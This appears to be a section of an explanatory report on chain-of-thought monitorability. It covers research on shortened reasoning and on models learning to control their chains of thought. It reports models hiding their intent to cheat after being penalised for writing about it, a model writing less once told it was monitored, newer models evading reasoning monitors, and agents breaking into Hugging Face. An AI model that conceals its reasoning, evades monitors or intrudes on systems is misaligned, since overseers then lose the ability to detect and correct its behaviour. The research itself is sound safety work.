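A mention rate measured on one model may not apply to another, because training can change how a model reasons, how much it writes and how consistently it behaves. Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied training that shortens reasoning, which developers want because every token costs money. They used three methods on three small models. One method cut off reasoning at a fixed limit, another trained the model to write the number of tokens specified in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct answers that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

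After training, the models' reasoning was usually less useful for predicting their answers to altered questions. Normalised simulatability gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the models had become less consistent, not because they had left out important reasons. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training, it also predicted diabetes for about half the patients with slightly raised glucose and about a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning changed much less than its predictions and still named glucose as the main factor. The gain on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

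Shortening the reasoning didn't always reduce the gain. The third method cut one model's reasoning by 65%, and the gain rose slightly, from 29.8% to 33.1%. Much of what the model had been writing evidently didn't help predict its answers.

Monitorability declined less. When the researchers gave the models information about a user's political views, a monitor could still detect that the models had adapted their answers, even when their reasoning was much shorter. The monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08. In a medical test, the prompt included a claim that most doctors or colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Scores usually fell by 0.1 or less, but the heaviest compression reduced one model's score from 0.87 to 0.62.

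In some of these cases the model stopped mentioning the claim. In others it kept the claim but presented it as support for a conclusion it had already reached, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". In one model, the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. This is a problem for the Bayesian calculation, which treats every mention alike. A reader may see the hint in the text and still not realise that it decided the answer.

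Training that punishes a model for what it writes is more dangerous. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. Davies and Bearman warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that such training rewards the model for concealing bad behaviour instead of changing it. After enough of this training, a chain of thought with no sign of bad intentions would be almost worthless as evidence that the model was behaving well.

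### Models that can choose what to write

One reason to trust chains of thought used to be that models were bad at controlling them. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in 2026, measures how well models can control their reasoning. Each task combines an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lowercase. A model that can't follow such harmless instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning well either.

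Models have quickly become better at controlling their chains of thought. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. One example required models to alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on how to comply and then failed, while Astra wrote the whole calculation that way and got the right answer.

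OpenAI hasn't found the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant degree, and that the difference doesn't come from the model's design. The increase goes along with Astra's greater ability to answer without writing out its reasoning first. This may be because a model that relies less on written reasoning has more freedom in what it writes there, but that is only a guess.

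A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily disguise it, and most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to hide something. But in one test, Astra wrote much less when the researchers mentioned that someone was monitoring its reasoning, even though they hadn't asked it to hide anything. A mention rate measured when a model doesn't know about the monitor might therefore be too high for a model that does.

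The trend has continued. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still finds the model's reasoning readable and informative. They also report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers regularly publish five measurements, including how readable the reasoning is and how much reading it helps compared with watching the model's actions alone. They found that none of the three companies publishes all five.

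### Whether the sceptics go too far

A 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that people had become too ready to dismiss written reasoning. It points out that many experiments test whether the answer depends on anything besides the text, because nobody knows what the model actually did and so the reasoning can't be compared with it. The answer often does, but people's decisions also depend on things they leave out of their explanations, and we don't conclude that those explanations are worthless.

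The post also objects to experiments that put mistakes into a model's reasoning and check whether its answer follows them. If a machine took control of your voice, it could make you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most people speak in Paris is... If the machine then switched off and you finished the sentence with "French", you would be telling the truth, but the experiment would count you as unfaithful because your answer didn't follow from the reasoning you were made to say. The objection is a good one, because an answer that ignores a planted mistake shows that the model had the right information, but is little evidence of how it reasons when nobody interferes.

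The post then compares chains of thought with other ways of studying a model, such as sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the calculation and produce a list of features that researchers have to interpret. A chain of thought is already in English and is part of the calculation itself. The post suggests that if someone invented a tool that described a network's inner workings this clearly, researchers would call it a breakthrough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later built a tool along these lines for activations, and its descriptions also contain invented details.

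There are good objections to parts of this argument. Besides leaving things out, models sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with the answer, as the models Turpin tested did when they followed the pattern of As. Astra can also now do so much without writing that models' need for text in long calculations, which the post relies on, is less of a safeguard than it was in 2024. And Astra's reasoning became less informative even though, as far as OpenAI can tell, its training didn't reward it for hiding anything, contrary to the post's prediction that reasoning would become unfaithful mainly under such rewards.

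Average results may also falsely reassure people who are worried about rare failures. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not be enough where a single failure would be serious. A bank that wants to know roughly how a model assesses loans can benefit from explanations that are usually right, but someone looking for the one run in ten thousand in which a model sabotages its work can't rely on them in the same way.

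Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what models write from what they omit. The post makes a strong case for taking what they write seriously, while the sceptics' best evidence mostly concerns the motives models state and what they omit. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. Davies and Bearman also cite an incident in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitor on those agents, and believes the monitor would probably have caught them.
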